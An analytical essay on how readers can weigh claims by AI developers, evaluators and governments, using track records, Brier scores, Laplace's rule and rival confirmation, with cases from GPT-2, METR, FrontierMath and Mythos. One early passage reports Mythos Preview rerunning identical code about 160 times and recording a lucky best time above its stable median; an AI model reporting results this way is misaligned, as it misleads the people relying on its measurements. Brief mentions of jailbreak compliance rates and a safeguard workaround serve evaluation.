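When readers can't test a claim, they can look at how the same source's earlier claims turned out. Goldman thought this might be the best evidence a layperson has about an expert. Some AI developers and evaluators have been making claims for years, but their records are hard to score because many of the claims were vague, the developer was often the only one who could see what happened next, and some of the people involved have changed employers.

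### What a record has to contain

A source has to state its claims before anyone knows the outcomes, or it can claim to have expected whatever happens. Someone other than the source should judge the outcomes. The record also has to include the failures, because if a developer makes eight claims and advertises only the four that came true, its record looks perfect. Anthropic's ledger of sealed findings comes closer to this standard than most of what AI companies publish.

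Leaving out failures can distort even a small record. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. Anyone who saw only the best time would overestimate the code's speed.

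Past claims also have to resemble the present one to be useful evidence. A developer that has reported its coding scores accurately for years has shown that it can run a coding test, but this is weak evidence that it can judge a biological danger.

### Scoring a forecast

If a source attaches probabilities to its claims, readers can measure its accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 if a claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

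Suppose two developers each make four claims, three of which prove true. One gave every claim a probability of 95% and the other gave every claim 75%. The confident developer scores (3 × 0.05² + 0.95²)/4, or about 0.23, and the cautious one scores (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4, or about 0.19. The cautious developer's lower score is better, because the confident developer's one mistake raised its score sharply. If all four claims had been true, the confident developer would have done better, scoring 0.0025 against 0.0625, so four claims are far too few to rank anyone.

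The score rewards honesty. If a claim really has a probability *q* of being true and the speaker states *p*, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The speaker can't change the second part, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. This only deters exaggeration if somebody keeps score and the speaker cares about the result.

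### From past claims to the next one

Most developers don't state probabilities, and readers can then only count how often they were right. Laplace's rule of succession turns that count into a forecast. If a source has been right *s* times out of *n*, the probability that its next claim is right is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

A source that has been right four times out of four therefore has an estimated 5/6 chance, or 83%, of being right on its next claim. For a source that has been right twenty times out of twenty, the estimate is 21/22, or 95%. If the first source was actually right four times out of eight and hid the failures, the estimate is 50%.

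The rule assumes that the source is right with some fixed probability *r*, and that every value of *r* between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first claim. After four correct claims, each value of *r* has a weight proportional to r⁴. The weighted average of *r* is the integral of r⁵ divided by the integral of r⁴, which is (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6.

The 5/6 figure is too high if the new claim is more surprising than the earlier ones. Suppose each earlier claim was about as likely to be true as false before the source made it. A probability of 5/6 is odds of 5 to 1, so the source's word had a likelihood ratio of about 5. If the new claim starts with a probability of 10%, the same ratio raises it only to 36%. Hume's caution about unusual events therefore applies even to a source with a perfect record.

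### Records that do not carry over

A source may be honest only when little is at stake. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance that a developer is always honest, and a 30% chance that it lies when a lie would earn enough. In either case, the developer would report twenty minor test results truthfully. The twenty reports show that it is competent, but they aren't evidence that it is always honest, so the reader should still put that chance at 70% when the developer announces something that could double its sales.

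The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that AI companies hardly ever use warnings as hype, because false alarms no longer serve their interests and people could readily confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. This argument is good for claims about software flaws, which maintainers can check, but much weaker for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's claim that the model's unusual gains came from human researchers. He also thinks that companies tend to understate their real fears, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't see what those fears are.

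Precautions also make warnings harder to test, because they can prevent the harm that would have confirmed them. Suppose that a real danger has a 60% chance of causing visible harm within a year, and that a precaution cuts this chance to 6%. With the precaution, the chance of a year without visible harm is 94% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't. Such a year should therefore lower a reader's belief in the danger from 50% to only 48%. Without the precaution, it should lower that belief to 29%.

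Most warnings will be false alarms, even when they are well judged. In the earlier example of a minor precaution, acting made sense at any probability above 2.5%. If a developer acts whenever a danger is 5% likely, the danger will turn out not to be real about 19 times in 20. Critics who count those 19 cases as failed predictions are mistaken, because the developer gave the danger only a 5% chance each time.

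The "cannot rule out" statements are worse, because no outcome can contradict them. OpenAI's August statement about Astra would have been just as true if the September evaluations had gone the other way. Companies could fix this by stating probabilities. If a company gives each of ten models a 20% chance of crossing the threshold and two cross it, its Brier score is 0.16, which readers can compare with the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% each time.

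### What happened after GPT-2

The best-known warning in the field dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI withheld the full version and released one less than a tenth of the size, because it feared that people would use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

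OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in May and August and the full version in November, to give people time to study each one before the next.

Later evidence supported OpenAI's description of the model. OpenAI reported in August that, in a test by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. (A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would.) OpenAI was also right that others could reproduce the work. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and meant to release it in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

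The fears about misuse are harder to assess. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but until that day the public had only had the smaller versions. Those versions are a fair guide to the full model, since readers in another Cornell survey found the second-largest nearly as credible, scoring it 6.72 out of 10 against 6.91. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Its detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, and the company had said in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, so some misuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

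OpenAI could see more of how people used GPT-3, the next model, because customers accessed it through the company's own servers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. Many were doing things OpenAI had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Spam was on the 2019 list, so the forecast wasn't entirely wrong, but OpenAI had designed its early rules largely around political disinformation. It had limited the length of the model's output for that reason, and later found that the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

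People draw opposite lessons from this history. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's "early playbook" and points out that society adjusted to the models that followed GPT-2. thezvi's earlier post, *Claude Mythos*, accepts that GPT-2 was harmless but considers the concern reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what it had. He thinks Mythos is different because the danger is specific.

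The second lesson fits the record better, because OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do and probably wrong about how much harm would soon follow. The case is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of harm, but hardly any reason to doubt that Mythos Preview can find flaws. Even if readers count this single case as a plain failure, Laplace's rule gives the next warning of the same kind a probability of (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one third, of being right.

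It is also unclear whose record this is. The 2019 announcement lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark among its authors, and all three later helped found Anthropic. Their judgment in 2019 may be better evidence about Anthropic today than about OpenAI. But OpenAI did not open its models to outside developers until June 2020, so none of the three had a model to sell in 2019. A record made under one set of incentives is weaker evidence of how the same people behave under another.

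### The biology precautions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them. Safety filters usually interfere with testing warnings about dangerous capabilities, but a later experiment gave people the models without those filters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, including Opus 4, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

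The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had made their own assumptions about this number when they planned the trial, and a companion study had asked subject experts and experienced forecasters to predict it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
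| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Both groups expected AI to more than double the success rate, but five people succeeded without it and four with it. If the observed rates are the true ones, the forecasters' prediction of 27% added (0.27 − 0.052)², or about 0.048, to their expected Brier score for each person with AI, while their prediction of 12% added 0.003 for each person without it. They were too optimistic about novices in general, but most of their error came from overestimating the effect of AI.

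So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if AI made no difference. On its own, the non-significant result favours no effect over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of only about 95/64 = 1.5.

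After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. The people with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results are exploratory, but they suggest that AI helped a little and that the main measure was too coarse to show it.

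These results don't show what an expert could do with the same models. Novices often can't spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial also provides no direct evidence about models released after August 2025, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. But it may have been too easy in other ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

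The trial is an inconclusive test of Anthropic's judgment. The company said only that it had not ruled out Opus 4 giving novices a large advantage, and the trial, with an interval that reaches 2.62, doesn't rule that out either. The forecasters made a testable prediction that proved wrong, which is a reason to discount similar predictions about novices in laboratories. The trial itself is fairly trustworthy because the researchers registered their main measure in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board that approved publication.

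### Claims about Mythos Preview that shrank

Anthropic's employees have a short track record. They reported early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, but these proved smaller when colleagues followed up. Anthropic does not say how many such reports there were. If there were five, Laplace's rule would give the next reported contribution a 1/7 chance of being as large as it first looked.

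Some of the shrinkage should be expected because Anthropic followed up on claims of success, which it acknowledges creates a selection bias. People notice and report the contributions that look largest, and they tend to overestimate these. Nobody looked for contributions that employees had underrated, so the follow-up shows that the enthusiastic reports were too high, but not that employees' estimates were too high on average.

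The same staff told Anthropic in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Their early enthusiasm may have inflated this figure too. Anthropic had already concluded that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because research also depends on computing power, so a lower figure would strengthen that conclusion. An outside test somewhat supports the idea that the ability was real but limited. An early version of the model rediscovered four of the five main insights behind unpublished machine-learning research, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it drew overconfident conclusions and did not complete the task.

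Retracting the claims made the model look less impressive, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But it also helped the company argue that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and crossing it would have caused Anthropic more trouble than a small loss of prestige. The retractions are therefore good evidence that early staff reports tend to overstate a model's capabilities, and weaker evidence that Anthropic corrects itself when doing so is against its interests.

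### When evaluators correct themselves

Evaluators need the same scrutiny, and METR has published an unusually detailed account of its own mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

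chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the software that fitted the curve penalised large values of *β*, so every curve was slightly too flat.

A flatter curve overstates a strong model's horizon, because most of METR's tasks are shorter than that horizon and the curve has to be extrapolated beyond them. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 8 hours if *β* is 1 and at about 11.3 hours if it is 0.8. METR (2026) found that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

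The same post also reports other, larger weaknesses. Equally reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all the tasks but only about 7 hours on METR's private tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that most of the gap comes from a handful of tasks on which the model did especially well. Errors in the human completion times may inflate the estimated horizon further. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured those times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

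Most of these changes would lower the horizons of the strongest models, so readers should probably adjust METR's highest figures down. The results would generally stay within the margins of error METR had already published, which were often a factor of two in each direction. METR's single numbers were therefore too high, but its stated uncertainty was about right. Anyone who quoted a number without its margin was assuming a precision METR had not claimed, and one of the measure's main authors had complained in January, in a post by METR (2026), that many people overstated its precision.

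Epoch AI reported a bigger error in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Anyone who had cited a low score as proof that AI couldn't do such mathematics had therefore been relying partly on wrong answers in the key.

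A correction proves that the evaluator was wrong at least once and suggests that other mistakes remain, but it also shows that somebody looked for mistakes and was willing to publish them. Which of these matters more depends on how often careful and careless evaluators issue corrections. Suppose a careful evaluator makes a serious error in 20% of its reports, then finds and publicly corrects three-quarters of those, or 15% of all its reports. A careless one makes a serious error in 40% and corrects a tenth of those, or 4% of all its reports. A correction is then almost four times as likely to come from the careful evaluator. About 6% of the careful evaluator's uncorrected reports are wrong, compared with about 38% of the careless one's.

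But a correction can be mild evidence of carelessness if outsiders found the error. If critics forced the careless evaluator to correct half of its mistakes, it would correct 20% of its reports, more than the careful one does. Epoch found its errors in its own review and warned readers a month before it had new scores, which counts in its favor. METR doesn't say who noticed the penalty, but it volunteered several weaknesses that mattered more.

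Small corrections are easier to publish and are weaker evidence of a developer's honesty. In June 2026 Anthropic amended its system card for Mythos 5, admitting that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that its published scores did not yet include. In the same update it changed a summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document. Both corrections are useful, but a developer hiding something serious could also have made them.

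Epoch's correction shows that even problems experts wrote and vetted can have an error rate of 42%. Readers therefore have little reason to assume that a secret benchmark is sound just because its owner has never corrected it.

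## Confirmation by rivals and governments

A claim is more likely to be true if a rival could tell that it was false and would gain by exposing it, but doesn't dispute it. This kind of support can make a claim more believable at once, while a track record takes years to build. The US government seemed to give Anthropic such support in 2026. The Defense Department was fighting the company in court when a senator said that Mythos had broken into most of the government's classified systems.

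### The Soviet Union and the Moon landings

The clearest example is the Soviet Union's acceptance of the American Moon landings. Soviet engineers had been tracking their own lunar probes since 1959, so they could receive radio signals from the Moon. One of those probes, Luna 15, was orbiting the Moon when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. In 1971 the two countries exchanged lunar samples, which let Soviet scientists compare American rock with soil that their own Luna 16 had brought back. The Soviet press reported the landing as fact, even though proof of a hoax would have been a great propaganda victory and the government could have published it without anyone's permission.

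A rival's silence supports a claim only if the rival could detect a false claim, would want to expose it and is free to speak. Suppose each condition has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others. The rival then exposes 0.95³, or about 86%, of false claims and stays silent about the other 14%. If it never disputes a true claim, its silence is about 7 times (1/0.14) as likely when a claim is true as when it is false. If any one of the three chances were 20% instead, the rival would stay silent about 82% of false claims, and this likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.2.

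Rivals also disparage true claims. If a rival attacked 30% of true claims and 86% of false ones, its silence would be about 5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (0.70/0.14). An attack would be about 0.35 times as likely (0.30/0.86), which would lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 26%.

If the Soviet Union had been unable to track a spacecraft to the Moon, its failure to dispute the American landings would not have been evidence that they happened, however much it wanted to embarrass the United States. In April 2026, most of Anthropic's competitors could not use Mythos Preview, so their silence was not evidence for Anthropic's claims either. Chinese developers had good reason to want to discredit an American company, but without access they couldn't know whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

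The Soviet government's silence would also have meant little if it had gained from the American success. Soviet rocket designers would have been worse witnesses than their government because an American landing helped them argue for more money. Several of Anthropic's launch partners could test Mythos but had little reason to belittle it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and security companies sell protection against the kind of attack that Mythos made more frightening. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Palo Alto Networks, called the model a "game changer". TheZvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, argues that if all the major security firms say the danger is real, it is real. Their engineers would probably have noticed a useless model, so their praise is some evidence that Mythos was capable. But a partner that found the model good and Anthropic's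 claims exaggerated had no obvious reason to say so.

People who know the truth may also be unable to speak. Many employees of AI companies have signed secrecy agreements, and officials with security clearances can go to prison for revealing classified results. If the United States had bought the Soviet Union's silence about a faked Moon landing, as some believers in a hoax suppose, the bargain would have had to hold even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when its former officials could have sold the story.

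### Statements against interest

A rival that openly concedes a claim provides better evidence than one that says nothing, because a silent rival may never have looked. American courts use a related idea. They usually exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their own money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A statement can meet this standard and still be wrong, because the speaker may have been sincere but mistaken.

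The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). After police found cocaine in his car, a man admitted he was transporting it but said it belonged to someone else. The court held that the exception covers only the remarks that damaged the speaker, not everything else he said in the same conversation. People often mix admissions with excuses, and an admission does not make the excuse more believable.

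Statements about AI also deserve more weight when they don't serve the speaker's interests. Stanislav Fort argues that the software around a model matters more than the model, which suits his company because it sells such software. He also concedes that Mythos Preview was better than small models at inventing a difficult step in an attack. That concession doesn't suit his company, so it deserves more weight, though it would deserve more still if he had seen the model do this himself instead of relying on Anthropic's account.

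### When competition brings out the truth

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modeled competing speakers in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). As in Milgrom's 1981 model, the speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they report. They showed that even a naive listener, who never wonders what a speaker is hiding, can reach the right decision if the speakers' interests conflict enough that at least one informed speaker prefers the right decision whenever the listener is about to make a wrong one. That speaker can then correct the mistake by proving the truth.

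Suppose a capability has a strength of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer wants readers to think it is higher, and a rival wants them to think it is lower. Both know the truth and can prove any true statement about it. A naive reader estimates the strength as the midpoint of whatever range remains possible. The developer proves that the strength is at least 0.6, so the reader estimates 0.8. The rival then proves that it is at most 0.6, and the reader's estimate falls to exactly 0.6.

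If secrecy prevents the rival from proving anything, the reader stays at 0.8. The rival can still accuse the developer of exaggerating, but it would do that whether or not the accusation was true, so the accusation isn't evidence. The reader also stays at 0.8 if the rival has proof but shares the developer's interest in a high estimate.

Giving rivals access helps less than it does in the model, because it is much easier to prove that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. A rival with access can refute a false claim of safety with a single demonstration, but it may never be able to refute a false claim of danger, because the developer can always reply that the rival used the system badly.

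If a developer claims that no other model can do what its restricted model does, a rival without access to that model can still disprove the claim by getting the same result with another one. AISLE tried this with small public models and partly succeeded. Even if such a test shows that the restricted model is not unique, the model may still be strong.

### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

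Most parties that comment on dangerous AI can gain from either kind of claim. For each party, the last column of this table gives an example of a statement that would damage its own interests and would therefore be unusually believable.

| Party | What it can gain from an alarming claim | What it can gain from a reassuring claim | A statement against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Customers, investors, rules that burden smaller rivals | Permission to release, fewer safeguards | Its best-known result was weaker than it had announced |
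| Competing developer | A market for its own restricted model | A rival that looks less advanced | The rival's model can do something that its own cannot |
| Safety institute | A larger budget and more access | Good relations with developers | A model that it had warned about is ordinary |
| Security agency | A larger budget and new powers | Concealment of its weaknesses or its weapons | Its own networks failed a test |
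| Government opposed to regulation | A reason to control a company it dislikes | Fewer demands for new laws | The country needs rules that it had rejected |

Competing developers are the least reliable check on an alarming claim, because they can all profit if AI looks powerful, even when they disagree about whose model is best. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on the blog Schneier on Security, notes that OpenAI followed Anthropic by announcing that GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for general release. This was a claim about OpenAI's own model and did not confirm what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview. A company with a restricted model also gains when customers believe that restricted models are powerful, so the two announcements are weak support for each other.

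The companies' interests did conflict over whether Anthropic was ahead. Schneier and Lie saw no reason to believe that Mythos Preview was unique. AISI's tests later gave this view some support, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one simulated network attack as often as the early version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI again had a reason to want its model to seem powerful when it said in September that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capabilities. For a reader who doubts both companies, an admission by OpenAI that Mythos could do something its own models couldn't would have been stronger evidence than either of these announcements.

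Security agencies also have conflicting motives. An agency that reports a growing threat can ask for more money to meet it. But an agency that attacks foreign networks may want to conceal a useful new weapon, and one that defends its own networks may want to hide how easily those networks fail. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive is stronger.

A government's concern about dangerous AI should be more credible if that government opposes regulation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's AI policy, including a scheme for collecting the results of developers' safety tests. In June 2026, after Mythos, he signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Participation was voluntary,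 so the reversal was modest, but the administration had little to gain by inventing a reason for it.

However, the reversal may not be independent of Anthropic. Fortune reports that by late April the company had briefed officials at two of the agencies responsible for cybersecurity and AI standards. If officials were only repeating that briefing, their statements would add no evidence beyond the company's own claims.

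### What officials said about the NSA's test

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began over a contract worth about $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) reports that on 4 March the department formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. Anthropic sued. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the department's blacklist stand in April.

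The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and is part of the Defense Department, was apparently using Mythos Preview by then. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites an April Axios report in which two unnamed sources said the agency had access. TechSpot cites a later *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use the model. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

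On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd has not publicly confirmed it.

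*The Economist* printed the quotation three days later, and people on social media turned it into an announcement by the NSA that it had been hacked. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the government was testing its own defences. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said that it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally and that he himself should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. In a later update, copied out by a Hacker News commenter, an unnamed US official said that Warner had misunderstood General Rudd, who had used the phrase about hours and weeks to describe a test of internal network security.

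On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), the official said that Mythos found some of them within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The summary of TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) nonetheless describes the finding as confirmed by the US government.

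| Claim about the test | Public support by the end of June |
|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in classified systems | Warner's secondhand account and an unnamed official |
| It found some of them within hours | The same two accounts, and an unnamed official's account of Rudd's words |
| It broke into almost all of the systems | Warner alone, and an official said that he had misunderstood |
| It did this without expert help | None |
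| Other models could not have done it | None |

The Associated Press and Joshi may have spoken to the same official. Suppose an official would give such an account 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One account then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and accounts from two independent officials have a combined ratio of 9. If there is an even chance that both accounts came from one official, the probability of hearing both is 48% if they are true (the average of 60% and 36%) and 12% if they are false (the average of 20% and 4%). The ratio is then 4, not much higher than for one account.

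Warner also had a reason to tell an alarming story, because he wanted mandatory testing and used the story as evidence for it. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he said "thank God it was Anthropic" and warned against depending on voluntary testing by a less ethical chief executive. This could explain why he remembered the most dramatic version, but it doesn't suggest that he invented the story, since Rudd could have contradicted him.

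Rudd had less reason to exaggerate, because the story made his own networks look weak. But he had led the NSA only since March, so he could blame earlier leaders and cite the weaknesses when asking for more money. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) reports that he came from special operations and that some senators had opposed his appointment because he lacked experience in cyber operations. He was probably repeating what his staff had told him, so the account passed through one more person before it reached Warner's audience.

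The test is plausible, and together the accounts are reasonable evidence that Mythos helped testers find flaws in classified networks quickly. They don't show how exceptional that was, because nobody has said how many flaws there were, which version of the model the testers used, how much access they started with, or how long the same team would have needed with another model.

### Did the dispute make the confirmation stronger?

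The department complained that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier, and a powerful model does not contradict that. It may even help the department's case, since an unreliable supplier is more worrying if its product is powerful. Confirmation from a hostile department would be very strong evidence if the department had wanted to show that Anthropic's models were weak.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, is the best test of this on the record. According to SecurityWeek, he had come to see Anthropic's ethical restrictions as an irrational obstacle and said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". Yet Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* reports that he later told CNBC that Mythos was a "national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. He repeated the phrase at a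 security conference, where he also said the department would not use Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk.

Michael's praise is stronger evidence than a launch partner's, because he disliked the company and had no investment in it. But it was not quite a statement against interest, because he could admit that the model was powerful without weakening the case for the blacklist, as long as he denied that the military needed Anthropic, which he did. It is also unclear whether he had seen the NSA's results or was relying on what Anthropic had told officials.

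The NSA's reported use of the model was more awkward for the department, which had argued in court that Anthropic's tools could endanger national security. The NSA probably would not have undermined its own department's case to use a tool it found useless. If the reports are accurate, they are good evidence that the model was useful to experts, but the agency might have done the same for a model only slightly better than its competitors.

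In June, the day after Warner spoke, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The order is weak evidence about what Mythos can do, because the reason for it is unclear. Anthropic said the order did not specify the concern, and The CyberSec Guru found three competing explanations. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, some commentators connected the order to the NSA's test, and other reports said that officials feared a South Korean partner's suspected ties to China. The order could also have been part of the government's feud with Anthropic.

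The order also reversed some of the incentives. In April, Anthropic benefited from stressing how far its new model surpassed earlier ones. In June, it wanted its products back on the market, and it said that the technique that worried officials had revealed only a few simple flaws, which other public models could also find. Each statement served the company's interests at the time, but the two are compatible, because the first concerned Mythos Preview at its best and the second a particular way of misusing Fable 5.

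More than 100 security experts and leaders also asked the government to withdraw the order. According to the Associated Press, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Both phrases supported their case, because defenders needed good models, and keeping these ones from foreigners would achieve little if other models were also good at this. Their best evidence was that many of them regularly used other models for the same work.

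### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has also tested models from a country it regards as a rival. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the best American model did better on almost all of the benchmarks, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found the Chinese models easier to misuse. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

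These findings suited the government, which wanted customers at home and abroad to choose American products. The commerce secretary used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. If they rested only on a rival's word, they would be weak evidence, because an evaluator with this motive might choose benchmarks on which DeepSeek does badly.

But DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat many of the tests. DeepSeek could detect an error and had a commercial reason to expose it. Independent researchers with no stake in either country could also detect errors. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts described. Such checks work better for reproducible results than for the choice of tests, because repeating a test can confirm the score even if the benchmark was badly chosen.

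If the government had reported that a Chinese model was the world's best at attacking networks, its interests would have been harder to judge. The finding would have embarrassed officials who had promised American dominance, but it would have helped agencies that wanted more money and American developers that wanted fewer rules. A report that a foreign rival is strong is therefore not always a statement against interest, and readers should ask which part of the government is making it.

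Nobody outside the government and Anthropic could repeat the NSA's test. Anthropic's opponents in the Defense Department may have been able to see the results, but readers learned about them only through people who chose to speak.

### When the confirmation is also secret

A secret government test changes whom readers have to trust. This can be an improvement, because the NSA has more experience attacking networks than almost anyone and doesn't profit from sales of Mythos. But readers still don't know how many attempts Mythos made, how much human help it had or how weaker models performed. They also can't tell how often the agency would endorse a false claim.

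The problem has grown as the government has taken a larger part in testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. If the agency says nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no danger, found one and classified the finding, or never had access.

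Named officials have said more since then, but in general terms. In November, amid other widely reported outages, some of the NSA's internal communications went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who denied that there had been an attack and said such problems happen when systems go down for patches and upgrades. He said AI could scan systems more quickly and had increased "the ability to identify vulnerabilities". Warner made a similar point the same day. Clayton serves an administration that has resisted AI regulation, so his agreement with Warner is useful evidence about AI in general. But neither man was reported to have named Mythos, and the explanation also helped the government calm people who feared an attack.

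Secret evidence would be more convincing if people with opposing interests could examine it and speak about the result. The congressional intelligence committees could do some of this, since they include members of both parties who receive classified briefings. A Republican who opposed mandatory testing would have been a better witness than Warner if they had seen the NSA's results and given the same account. Without revealing how the model attacked anything, members could say whether it had found serious flaws, whether experts had guided it and whether another model had done as well on the same networks.

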